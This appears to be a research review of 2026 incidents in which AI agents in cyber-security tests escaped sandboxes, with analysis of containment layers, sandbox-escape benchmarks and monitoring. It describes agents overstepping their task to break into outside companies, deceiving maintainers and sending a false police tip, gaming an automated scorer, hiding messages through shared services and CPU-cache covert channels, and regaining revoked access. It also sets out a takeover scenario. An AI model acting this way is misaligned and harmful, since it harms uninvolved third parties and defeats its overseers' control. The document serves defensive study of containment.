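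### What operators used to assume

Before the summer of 2026, much of the planning treated people as the attackers and the developer as the victim. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026) drew on 39 experts to map the risks of letting outside evaluators test companies' models before or after release. Most of its seven risk categories, such as model theft and stolen credentials, concern the developer's model and secrets. The paper mentions misbehaviour by the model but explicitly focuses on human agency. That focus was reasonable for a paper about access, but it leaves out the kind of harm that Irregular's exercises had already caused by then.

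*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published in February 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that some developers' frameworks already separated deliberate misuse from unintended hazards. But test environments did not always reflect this distinction. Anthropic acknowledges that a cyber range can look low-risk when it contains only fictional companies, but the agent had a real internet connection.

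OpenAI's threat model did not include agents working together. In June, its staff saw agents using the package service as a message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the importance of this. The company now warns against assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or is limited by what a few people can keep track of. It also warns that agents can combine weaknesses that look minor on their own.

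UK AISI admits that its decision to allow open internet access became outdated as models grew more capable. It adds that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told not to deceive people online. A sandbox can therefore become inadequate when a more capable model is put inside it, even if its settings stay the same. A standard that requires a review only when the environment changes would not trigger one in this case.

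### The threats and what they demand

The mildest case is an agent that mistakes a real system for a simulated one and would stop if it knew better. It mainly needs accurate information, including a clear scope, a correct statement of whether it has internet access, and fictional names that no real person or organization uses. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were largely of this kind. Its later experiments undermined that view, so a standard that assumed only honest mistakes would have been too weak for the models that caused the harm.

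A reckless agent continues even when it knows it might hurt someone. Better information has less effect on it, so the barriers have to hold whatever the agent believes. Solvable tasks and a working way to quit also reduce the pressure to look for another route. Recklessness does not imply a hidden agenda. In its incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

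Some agents deliberately defeat barriers. Designers have to assume that such an agent will look for unknown flaws in the sandbox and may also attack the monitoring. OpenAI's new research architecture assumes that any one task, service or machine may already be compromised, and uses independent controls to limit the damage. A harder threat is an agent that also hides its actions from investigators, though the events of 2026 provide less evidence of this. OpenAI's agents tried to fool an automated scorer, but the company found little sign that they were trying to thwart human reviewers. UK AISI's agent deceived outsiders rather than the people investigating it.

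Limits on individual agents do not limit what many agents can do together. Wijk and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents noticed one another through the package service, which did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents also set up "trip-wires" that would send information about the scorer back to the board after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. To contain a group, operators have to separate the runs, remove what earlier runs leave behind, and count the computing budget across all of them. Operators can clean their own storage but not a public website, where UK AISI's agents left instructions and accounts for others to use.

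An outsider can also redirect an otherwise well-behaved agent by hiding instructions in what it reads. Designers must assume that any untrusted text might control the agent's next action, and restrict what the agent may do after reading it. The outsider might be another agent. OpenAI's message board worked partly because agents accepted requests from strangers, and the company now plans to train models to resist manipulation through unverified channels.

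A person can misuse a model on purpose. The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025. The attackers, whom Anthropic believed to be linked to China, tricked Claude with extended role-play. Someone with access to a test version without its usual safeguards would have less need to trick it. Laboratories therefore have to restrict who can use these versions and log what each person does with them. This threat is the closest to those in conventional security, and Hurel and colleagues' categories suit it well.

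Finally, a supplier may provide an environment that doesn't work as described. This can happen without malice, as it did in the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The laboratory has to check the environment itself and agree in writing with the supplier on which systems are connected. Anthropic now says suppliers' infrastructure needs the same monitoring and hardening as its own.

Real incidents combine these threats. In the Irregular exercises, a faulty environment exposed real companies to reckless agents. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. Better-behaved models might have prevented them too. But if sandbox designers rely on the model's good behaviour and model trainers rely on the sandbox, one failure is enough to cause harm.

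### Protecting outsiders from the operator

In conventional security, an organisation starts by listing its assets and considering who might attack them. By that measure, some of the failed tests were well designed. Anthropic ran its testing on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. UK AISI put its agents in virtual machines to protect the rest of its network, and none of the agents tried to break out. Both organisations protected themselves from their agents, but people outside remained exposed.

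The nearest conventional equivalent is insider risk, the danger that an employee will abuse legitimate access. Irregular argues that models pose a very different risk and have different patterns of normal activity. A security team can look for an employee who suddenly starts scanning the network, but an agent in a hacking exercise is supposed to do that, so existing monitoring tools flag much of its legitimate work. Insider-risk programmes are also mostly meant to protect the employer, and Irregular says the tools for protecting third parties from an automated, cyber-capable insider are limited.

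A company may reasonably accept a risk to its own database, because it will bear the loss, but it has no right to accept that risk for a stranger, who gets no benefit from the test and has had no chance to prepare. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, was most concerned that the victim was a third party and not the company running the test. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that OpenAI was lucky the breach had hit another AI company and not ordinary people.

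Hobbhahn has a point, because many organisations could not have detected and reconstructed the intrusion as Hugging Face did. The first two victims Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing until then. An operator therefore can't count on outsiders to raise the alarm.

If protecting outsiders is a separate goal, a review has to cover the agent's outbound access as thoroughly as inbound access to it, and monitoring has to look for harm to others. UK AISI's alarm went off because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, which is a typical sign of theft from the organisation. The alarm happened to reveal an attack on someone else, but it might not have gone off if an agent had deceived a maintainer through an ordinary website.

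### Ordinary security failure or early loss of control?

Observers disagree about how new this problem is. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the legal scholar Klonick (2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach shows ordinary firms cutting corners. Klonick says OpenAI disabled its safeguards, built poor containment and then described the failure in a way that advertised its models. Klonick also quotes Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The practical worry is that lawmakers impressed by talk of escaping machines will choose kill switches over less exciting measures such as independent audits of testing.

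In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says that systems in ExploitGym are designed to get around internet restrictions and hack into servers, and he blames OpenAI's sloppiness. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor, made a similar point to Live Science, comparing the models to a dog sent to fetch a ball with the garden gate open, which will go to the park if the easiest ball to find is there.

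These arguments fit Irregular's exercises better than the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in Irregular's exercises had an open way out, while OpenAI's agents had to use previously unknown vulnerabilities to defeat working controls. Many of OpenAI's agents also noted that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their task. Klonick wrote in July, before OpenAI published these details. The charge of carelessness is better supported, because OpenAI had already seen agents take over the package service and restarted the tests two days after taking the service offline.

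Others think the control failure is the important part. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it ridiculous to dismiss the incident as marketing, since OpenAI lost control of its models and did not notice for days. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, gives the most alarming interpretation in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Cotra writes that the attack seemed more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a complete takeover by AI.

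In Cotra's argument, agents first set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They then weaken the monitoring that might find it and bring newer models into the group. As the company hands over more of its work, the group gains control of the company and of future AI systems. Cotra thought in August that agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, but Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer.

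There is some evidence for the early part of this path. Agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service after the company had revoked their credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. On 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. But as far as anyone has shown, the agents sought this access to do well on a test. "More than halfway" expresses one investigator's alarm, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover, and the later steps require aims that these agents did not display.

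The security writer Bruce Schneier takes a position between the two. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, he calls what happened at UK AISI "genie behavior". He concludes from the published prompt that the models found loopholes in their rules and did not break them. This explanation fits a test whose rules said little about using the internet, but it does not account for agents that knew they were outside their task.

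The attack on Hugging Face was therefore both a security failure and a loss of control, though a temporary one with a narrow aim. The disagreement matters most for future incidents. If the problem is ordinary carelessness, known controls will be enough once companies apply them properly. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own today, but that this may change as models become stronger. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers already doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. A standard written only to address today's operator carelessness could therefore become outdated, as UK AISI's decision about internet access did.

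### One coding agent, seven threats

Suppose a software company uses an agent to repair its programs. The agent works in a virtual machine without direct internet access, but it can reach an internal package service that downloads software from public registries. It also holds a cloud credential for uploading finished programs to the company's storage, where customers download their updates. Every run shares this credential, which can also start new cloud machines.

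| Threat | What could happen | What the design has to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent mistakes real for simulated | It takes the live storage for a test copy and uploads a broken program | Test runs cannot reach live storage |
| Reckless agent | It lacks a file, so it starts a cloud machine with internet access and takes the file from someone's server | The credential permits uploads and nothing else |
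| Agent defeats barriers | It takes over the package service and attacks other companies through it | The service has its own strict limits on outside connections |
| Many agents | One run leaves a working attack in the package service, and hundreds of others use it | Runs have separate credentials and cannot write to shared storage |
| Outsider redirects the agent | Instructions hidden in a package make it add malware to an update | Someone other than the agent approves each release |
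| Person misuses the model | An employee uses a version without filters to attack a competitor | Few people can use that version, and each run is traceable to a person |
| Faulty supplier | The package service arrives with more internet access than its documentation describes | The company tests every connection from inside the sandbox |

A leak of the credential may endanger customers more than the company, because customers install whatever appears in the storage. A conventional review would ask what the company loses, so the credential would look harmless. OpenAI's agents tried something similar within the company's own systems, replacing a trusted container image in the package service's storage with one they controlled to try to get a target machine to run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. If a service like that had supplied customers, the attack could have harmed people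 outside the company.

Limiting what the credential permits would help against several of these threats, but it would not stop an agent from adding malware to an update it is allowed to upload. Requiring human approval could stop that if the reviewer noticed the malware. Neither measure would help if the agent took over the package service and used its internet connection.

The company also has to check whether its controls can fail together. If the package service both enforces the limits on outside connections and keeps the only log of those connections, an agent that takes it over can remove the limits and erase the evidence. A firewall and a separate log on machines the service can't change would remove that shared weakness.

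## How well do the layers of isolation hold?

Most sandboxes have several nested boundaries. For example, a program may run in a container inside a virtual machine, on a network with its own filters. Each boundary stops some actions, depends on other components, and makes the environment slower or less realistic. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance of failure, and isolation limits the damage as long as it holds.

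### Processes and containers

An operating system keeps processes out of one another's memory, but a process can usually open any file that its user can. Containers add further restrictions, and The Stack, a technology news site, describes three that Linux provides. Namespaces hide other processes, files and networks from the program in the container. Control groups limit how much processor time and memory it can use. Seccomp can block selected system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the kernel.

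A container adds little delay and runs most software unchanged, so work inside one can closely resemble work outside it. But its protection depends on its settings and on the kernel it shares with the host. gVisor reduces the dependence on the host kernel, though it slows programs that make many system calls, and some software does not run on it.

Settings are often a weaker point than the isolation software itself. Developers sometimes give a container extra privileges on its host so that a tool will work, and an agent that notices them may barely need to exploit a software flaw to escape.

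### What SandboxEscapeBench measured

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models find and use such weaknesses. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, comes mostly from UK AISI and has 18 tasks. In each task, the researchers run a container with a known weakness inside a virtual machine and put a flag in the virtual machine's files. The model gets a command line in the container and instructions to escape, but no information about the weakness. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine.

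Four tasks involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that runs each container, and six the kernel. The researchers rated every task from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would probably need for it.

The first tests covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. The rates were 27% for GPT-5.2, 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for GPT-OSS-120B, a model anyone can download. The strongest models did well on simple misconfigurations and escaped in 40% of runs at level 3, but no model succeeded at level 4 or 5. Larger token budgets raised the success rate, and many attempts cost about a dollar.

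GPT-5.2's score partly reflects how often it stopped early. It gave up in 92% of its failed runs, whereas Opus 4.5 always used its whole budget. A low score therefore does not prove that a model cannot escape.

When the researchers told Opus 4.5 what the weakness was, its success on hard tasks roughly doubled. Another agent's notes could provide the same help, so a container may be easier to break when agents can communicate across runs.

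The models also found four ways out that the researchers had not planned, two of which used default login credentials on the virtual machine. The researchers closed these gaps. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* concludes that even security-conscious teams easily leave openings in their containers.

UK AISI's summary also says no model solved the hardest scenarios, which would take an experienced professional one or two hours. This was out of date within about two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all 18 tasks at least once. Marchand and colleagues compare this with 56% for Opus 4.5, which probably means it solved ten of the 18 tasks at least once. The comparison exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because the newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget.

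Mythos Preview failed in 14 runs, about one in six if it made five attempts at each task. In all 14, it crashed its own sandbox. The researchers count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention and end the agent's run. But a crash could still do damage on a shared machine, where a kernel failure stops every container.

The benchmark can't show how often a well-maintained container would fail, because the researchers planted every weakness and nobody was monitoring the agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) reports that agents escaped from misconfigured containers, but hardened containers held in every test, both with gVisor and with runc, the standard program for running containers. The article is sponsored, and its author works for the security company Escape, but the result is consistent with the benchmark's. Careful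 settings and timely updates remove the kinds of weakness that Marchand and colleagues planted.

Operators do not always install updates promptly. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) points out that when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it failed to patch a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

Operators also cannot use a benchmark of models to find out whether their own containers have a dangerous setting. SandboxEval is better suited to this. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), it runs untrusted code in a test framework and checks for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access.

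### Virtual machines

Marchand and colleagues report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers a hypervisor the minimum for strong isolation and recommends putting a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary privileges.

The protection a virtual machine offers depends on everything that connects it to its host. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) notes that a useful virtual machine has to share some resources with the host and let people see its screen and move files in and out. Each of these features needs software that an agent could attack. In the firm's tests, an agent told to break out of an ordinary virtual machine did so quickly.

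InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker, software for running very small virtual machines (microVMs), provided some containment in these tests but still had vulnerabilities. MicroVMs have less to attack because they leave out most of the simulated hardware and conveniences of a full virtual machine. InfoQ recommends such minimal designs, along with fast updates.

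MicroVMs need fewer computing resources than full virtual machines but may be less realistic. Because they omit some features of a full machine, tasks that involve a graphical desktop or unusual hardware may not run properly.

### Network controls in two places

Network rules can be part of the sandbox or of the cluster, the group of machines that hosts the sandboxes. Sandbox rules can be precise enough to let one run reach a single website while another reaches nothing. But if the software that enforces them is on the agent's own machine, an agent that takes over the machine can change the rules.

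Controls at the cluster avoid this problem if they run on separate equipment. They are usually less precise, because a firewall that handles traffic from thousands of runs may lack information about what each task requires. In July, OpenAI's network controls still blocked an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its container, so at least some of the enforcement must have been beyond the agent's control.

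After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI required two separate layers of network isolation for its high-risk research, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster. It also added controls meant to stop agents, and any services they take over, from changing their own network boundaries or opening new routes. Even agents that took over a whole cluster should have few or no routes out.

A second layer adds less protection if it repeats the mistakes of the first. If engineers overlook the same kind of traffic in both sets of rules, an agent can get through both layers. OpenAI described its two-layer design on 26 August. Less than a month later, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

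Tight network rules also make environments less realistic and can leave tasks without something they need. Several of OpenAI's agents first looked for other routes because they could not reach a file. Blocking the network without supplying the file means the other layers must withstand more attempts to get around the block. OpenAI's August plan allowed high-risk runs to use stored copies of web pages for particular jobs, while other research could fetch live pages only with case-by-case approval.

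### Shared services and the confinement problem

Separate sandboxes often use the same services for packages, storage or website addresses. The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the danger in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), where he asked how a customer could let someone else's program process private data without it passing the data to the program's owner.

The most obvious way for a program to leak data is to store it where another program can read it. A program can also hide data in output it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services in Lampson's example. Finally, it can use something that nobody designed for communication, which Lampson called a covert channel. For example, a program could send a message in an agreed code by alternating between heavy and light use of a computer while another program measured how fast the machine responded.

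OpenAI's agents used the simplest of these methods when they left notes in the package service. A rule against connections between sandboxes did not stop this, because each agent needed to contact only the service. Any service can carry messages if one run can change it in a way that another can detect. Even a service that accepts no uploads may carry them if it keeps copies of recently requested files, because the second request for a file will usually be faster than the first, revealing that someone has already requested it.

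Lampson's strictest rule forbade a confined program from calling any other program. Few agents could do useful work under that rule. Lampson also gave a weaker rule, which requires that any untrustworthy service a confined program calls be confined too. OpenAI's package service had internet access, so it did not meet this condition. The company says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain.

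An operator can also give each run its own copy of a service and delete the copy afterwards. This prevents runs from exchanging files through the service, but the copies take storage and time to create, which matters when thousands of runs start at once. Covert channels are harder to remove because programs on the same machine share its hardware. Lampson noted that blocking these channels completely could mean slowing programs down, and that limiting how much information the channels can carry may slow them less.

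### Credentials kept outside

A proxy can keep credentials out of an agent's reach, but the protection depends on both the proxy and the service that accepts the credentials. Engineers must also write rules for every service, and a credential that expires quickly can interrupt a long task.

In June, agents used the package service's weak shared credential to obtain administrator rights because the service did not check a request properly. A proxy that held the credential and attached it only to package downloads would probably have prevented this. Separate credentials for each run would also have let responders cut off one agent without disrupting the others and see more clearly what each run had done.

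### Matching the isolation to the test

Using every layer at full strength for every test would be slow and expensive. UK AISI released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025 to help evaluators choose suitable isolation for each test. The toolkit consists of three plugins for Inspect, the institute's open-source framework for testing models. The first runs small groups of containers with Docker Compose and suits simple tests. The second uses Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of containers, to simulate more complicated environments and add or remove containers as needed. The third creates virtual machines with Proxmox for high-risk tests.

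The accompanying protocol grades the isolation of tools, host and network separately, so evaluators can fit the isolation to the test. For example, a model that can only answer questions needs little host isolation, because it can't run code. An agent that writes programs may need a strong virtual machine but no internet access. The network rules matter most for a test that requires live websites. The institute wants the technical lead and a senior person responsible for the test to make these decisions case by case.

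UK AISI's own tests in July 2026 show why strong host isolation can't make up for an open network, since better virtual machines would not have protected the open-source maintainers.

The toolkit also depends on Inspect, which runs outside the sandbox but has to read the output from it. UK AISI acknowledges that an agent might one day use its output to attack Inspect's code. In 2025 the institute was mainly worried about agents accidentally damaging infrastructure. It described defences against models that attack their sandboxes as future research, but OpenAI's agents attacked theirs within a year.

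### OpenAI's rebuilt environment

OpenAI paused training, testing and other use of its strongest models with tools on 20 September 2026, after the incident with the outside chatbot. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Huxiu's *Agent是关不住的* (2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's report. That report, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, appeared on 23 October and describes how the company rebuilt the environment and then had its strongest models attack it.

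The main change is that OpenAI built what it calls "an offline world", which includes a web environment for training that does not need the internet. Agents can practise using websites there without reaching real ones, so they cannot submit a form to a police department or get at a password exposed on a stranger's page.

An offline world takes a lot of work to build and maintain. Its pages become outdated, and websites that depend on other people's activity are hard to copy convincingly. If the copy lacks something a task requires, the agent again faces an impossible task. A model that learns only from imitation websites could also start to treat real ones as simulated, a habit Anthropic suspects in its own models. The model would be better contained during training but could then behave more carelessly after release.

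OpenAI isolates agents with containers, microVMs and access controls in its cloud systems. The access controls limit what an identity may do, even after an agent has taken it over. An agent that escapes its container should still be inside a microVM, and one that also escapes the microVM should have few permissions and no direct route to the internet.

OpenAI tested these layers by red-teaming, or attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. Huxiu reports that the tests used several hundred billion tokens, thousands of times the largest budget for one attempt in SandboxEscapeBench. OpenAI also gave its agents source code, configuration details and information about vulnerabilities. Agents in an ordinary run would have to discover much of this themselves, so the tests were harder on the defences than most runs would be. This was sensible because an agent in a later run might get the same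 information from a leak or another agent.

The agents escaped a microVM and ran code on the host machine. SandboxEscapeBench excludes attacks on the hypervisor, so no one could have predicted this escape from its results. The escape is stronger evidence about OpenAI's environment than the tests of ordinary virtual machines, because OpenAI had hardened its microVMs.

The agents also obtained limited internet access through internal services after gaining control of part of the environment. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) likewise describes agents getting into restricted networks. Removing the package service had closed one route to the internet, but other services could still provide the connection that the sandbox lacked.

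Other agents exchanged messages even though OpenAI had isolated their tasks from one another. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes two agents that did this without a network connection or shared files. Each agent had its own microVM, but both used the same processor, which keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. One agent caused changes in speed that the other could measure, much as Lampson had described 53 years earlier. Agents also sent messages through the timing of shared storage and a shared store of website security certificates.

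These channels were too slow to have replaced July's message board, but they could still carry a password or a short hint. The SandboxEscapeBench results suggest that a hint about a weakness can help a great deal. The agents in the red-team tests had been looking for such channels, so their success shows that the channels exist but not that agents working on ordinary tasks would use them.

Putting each run on its own physical machine would prevent agents from communicating through a shared processor, but it would be very expensive for a laboratory that runs tens of thousands of agents, most of which need only part of a machine. The laboratory could instead reserve separate machines for the most dangerous tests and let less capable models share.

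OpenAI used the results to patch software, tighten network rules and adjust its monitoring. It also added checks after the microVM escape. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had also resumed internal use of its most advanced models.

The repairs address the weaknesses these agents found, but Huxiu notes that stronger models may find others. OpenAI had said in August that it was working towards continuous red-teaming by agents, partly because its systems change so often that a boundary can hold one week and fail the next.

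## Can guardrails and monitors stop an agent in time?

OpenAI's models escaped from an environment the company had just rebuilt to contain them, so a laboratory also needs ways to stop an agent that gets out. The laboratory can block a harmful action before it runs, or raise an alarm afterwards and rely on people to respond. In the incidents of 2026, most of the blocking safeguards were off and most of the alarms came late.

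### Blocking an action, or noticing it

Instructions are the easiest safeguard to add. OpenAI's Codex runs with standing instructions that encourage the model to stay within bounds, but nothing forces it to comply. Cyber classifiers can enforce limits, and in Anthropic's products a single flag from one is enough to end a session.

Action review puts a second model between the agent and its tools. Claude Code's version, auto mode, checks every proposed action that the user's rules don't already allow. If it denies one, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the software prompts the user for a decision. Codex has a similar feature, auto-review, which checks only the actions that need extra permissions.

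Guardrails and monitors can act before any harm occurs, but each action has to be assessed using only what has happened so far, and a false alarm stops legitimate work. Hugging Face found when it investigated the July attack that a commercial model's guardrails may not be able to distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Monitoring interferes less with an agent's work than guardrails do. Some monitors watch network traffic or the machines themselves, while others read the agent's transcript, including its chain of thought. An offline monitor reads the transcript after a run ends, so it can consider the whole run but can't undo anything the agent did. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems in less than an hour, so an alarm the next morning would have done little to help their owners.

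### How long the incidents went unnoticed

| Incident | Activity began | Someone noticed | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over the package service | 26 June | 27 June | Alert about network scanning |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet again and attack Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July | Alert about unusual account activity inside OpenAI |
| The same attack, as Hugging Face saw it | 9 July | By 13 July | Automated sorting of security alerts |
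| UK AISI's agents target people on GitHub | 25 July | 28 July | Traffic through Tor |
| Claude's first three known break-ins | April onwards | 24 July | Search of old transcripts |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 break-in | January | August | Collecting transcripts for outside reviewers |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic's own investigation |

OpenAI had the earliest warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning of machines in the research environment. According to OpenAI, responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not have to stop.

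The agents were therefore detected within a day of gaining administrator rights, but OpenAI's response to the alert was a mistake. It had two weeks to stop the test before the breach of Hugging Face, and would have lost little more than some results by doing so.

The next alert came on 5 July, only after the agents' traffic had made the package service unavailable. OpenAI took the service offline that day, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and the company did not detect suspicious activity again until 19 July. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That was about 46 hours after an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face production server.

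The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. Agents did much of their damage to OpenAI's own systems during that time. They read the 956 stored secrets at about 14:43, took over a machine that ran the package service just before 16:00 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. A response within two hours of the alert could have prevented all three.

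All three of these alerts fell on a weekend, as did the worst of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI does not say whether staffing played a part. But tests run every day, so a laboratory needs people who can stop them on weekends too.

UK AISI responded much faster. Its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert. Within an hour, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. But the agents had been active since 25 July and had already tried to deceive real people. UK AISI says the alert came from its general security monitoring and that a monitor built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

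Anthropic received no alert. It had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but mostly it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A random 10% sample would have had only about an even chance of including any of the seven runs that reached real systems, and the review would still have had to detect the problem.

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for incidents. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day and identified three incidents the next day. It found the January break-in only in August, while staff were assembling transcripts for METR. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, which had already gone public. Disclosure therefore helped uncover incidents that monitoring should have caught. If Hugging Face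 had kept quiet, several of these cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

### Reading alarms when the task is hacking

The June alert was for a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services that accept connections. On an office network, this would look like the start of an attack, but in a hacking test it may be an ordinary part of the task. That may help explain why the on-call staff were not more worried.

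Irregular has the same problem with its own exercises, where monitoring tools and classifiers also flag legitimate work. The real incidents happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run, so a reviewer who read only the beginning would have seen a normal exercise.

Attacks on real systems are rare, so even an accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the runs in which a model attacks a real system and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 simulations at Irregular's rate, there would be at most ten real incidents, and the monitor would probably catch them all. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, or around 100 for every real incident. After a few weeks of dismissing false alarms, staff might well start dismissing real incidents too.

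Break-ins were rarer in Anthropic's large search, appearing in only seven of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed, or roughly one in 1.3 million.

Careful reading is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of model time to study some 1,300 transcripts and the message board. That is around $300 per transcript, although the total includes experiments and repeated analyses that a routine monitor would not need. A laboratory could afford this after a serious incident but not for every run.

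An alarm is easier to interpret if it is based on where an agent connects. In an offline test, any connection to an outside address is wrong, and nobody has to decide whether the agent's hacking is legitimate. Even a failed attempt to connect is useful evidence. OpenAI's network controls refused an agent's connection to the internet on 9 July, two days before the breach of Hugging Face's servers began. OpenAI has since added controls that raise an alert when an agent tries to get around a network restriction, whether or not it succeeds. This kind of alarm would have helped UK AISI much less, because its agents had permission to use the internet.

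### What the missing safeguards would have done

Both companies later ran their safeguards on records of the incidents. Anthropic tested several on its three main break-ins.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Auto mode: share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
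| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions | Flagged the run only because the model wrote about the harm |

The cyber classifiers' perfect score is less impressive than it looks. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would have stopped a harmless run just as quickly. When Anthropic scored the models' actions without the instructions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, many of them from before the model had reached the internet. The classifiers would make such an attack very difficult for a customer, but a laboratory can't leave them on during a test of hacking ability.

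Anthropic estimates that auto mode would have prevented harm in two of the three incidents. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after auto mode denied an action, while Mythos 5 often tried again with simple changes, which auto mode also denied. Auto mode allowed nearly all of the research model's run because it looked so much like a normal capture-the-flag exercise. Auto mode's instructions tell the reviewing model not to block hacking that is an intended part of an exercise.

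The rule that three denials in a row trigger a question to the user widens the gap between the models. If each action had an independent chance of denial, any three consecutive actions would trigger a question about 29% of the time at Mythos 5's denial rate, but only about once in 2,900 times at the research model's. Denials probably come in clusters, so these figures are rough, but the user would almost certainly have been alerted to Mythos 5's actions and might never have been alerted to the research model's.

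The offline monitor missed Mythos 5 because the model's biased reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about half of the actions. But removing the reasoning would have made detection worse for the research model, whose actions alone did not raise a flag. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents, but it would have taken more computing and produced more false alarms. Anthropic has added another offline classifier, with instructions aimed at incidents like these, and plans to make the original monitor harder to mislead.

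Anthropic also tested the live monitors it built after the incidents and says they catch this behaviour reliably, without giving a rate.

OpenAI's most striking result, which is preliminary, is that its production instructions and harness could cut attacks on infrastructure outside the exercise more than a hundredfold. OpenAI attributes this to ChatGPT's setup in one passage of its report and to Codex's in another. Both passages use the word "can", which suggests that the figure is a best case. A reduction of that size would still be valuable, since it requires almost nothing extra when the agent acts, but it would not make a large test safe by itself. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredth of that is still seven, any of which could have posted a stolen password for others to use.

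Codex's auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. The company also estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had such monitoring in July, but mainly for staff using coding agents and not for research tests.

A day's warning would have been enough to stop the breach if somebody had acted on it. But the warning might have come too late for one Modal customer. Agents took over that customer's container on the morning of 9 July, almost two days before they got anything out of Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI does not say exactly when the hypothetical alert would have come.

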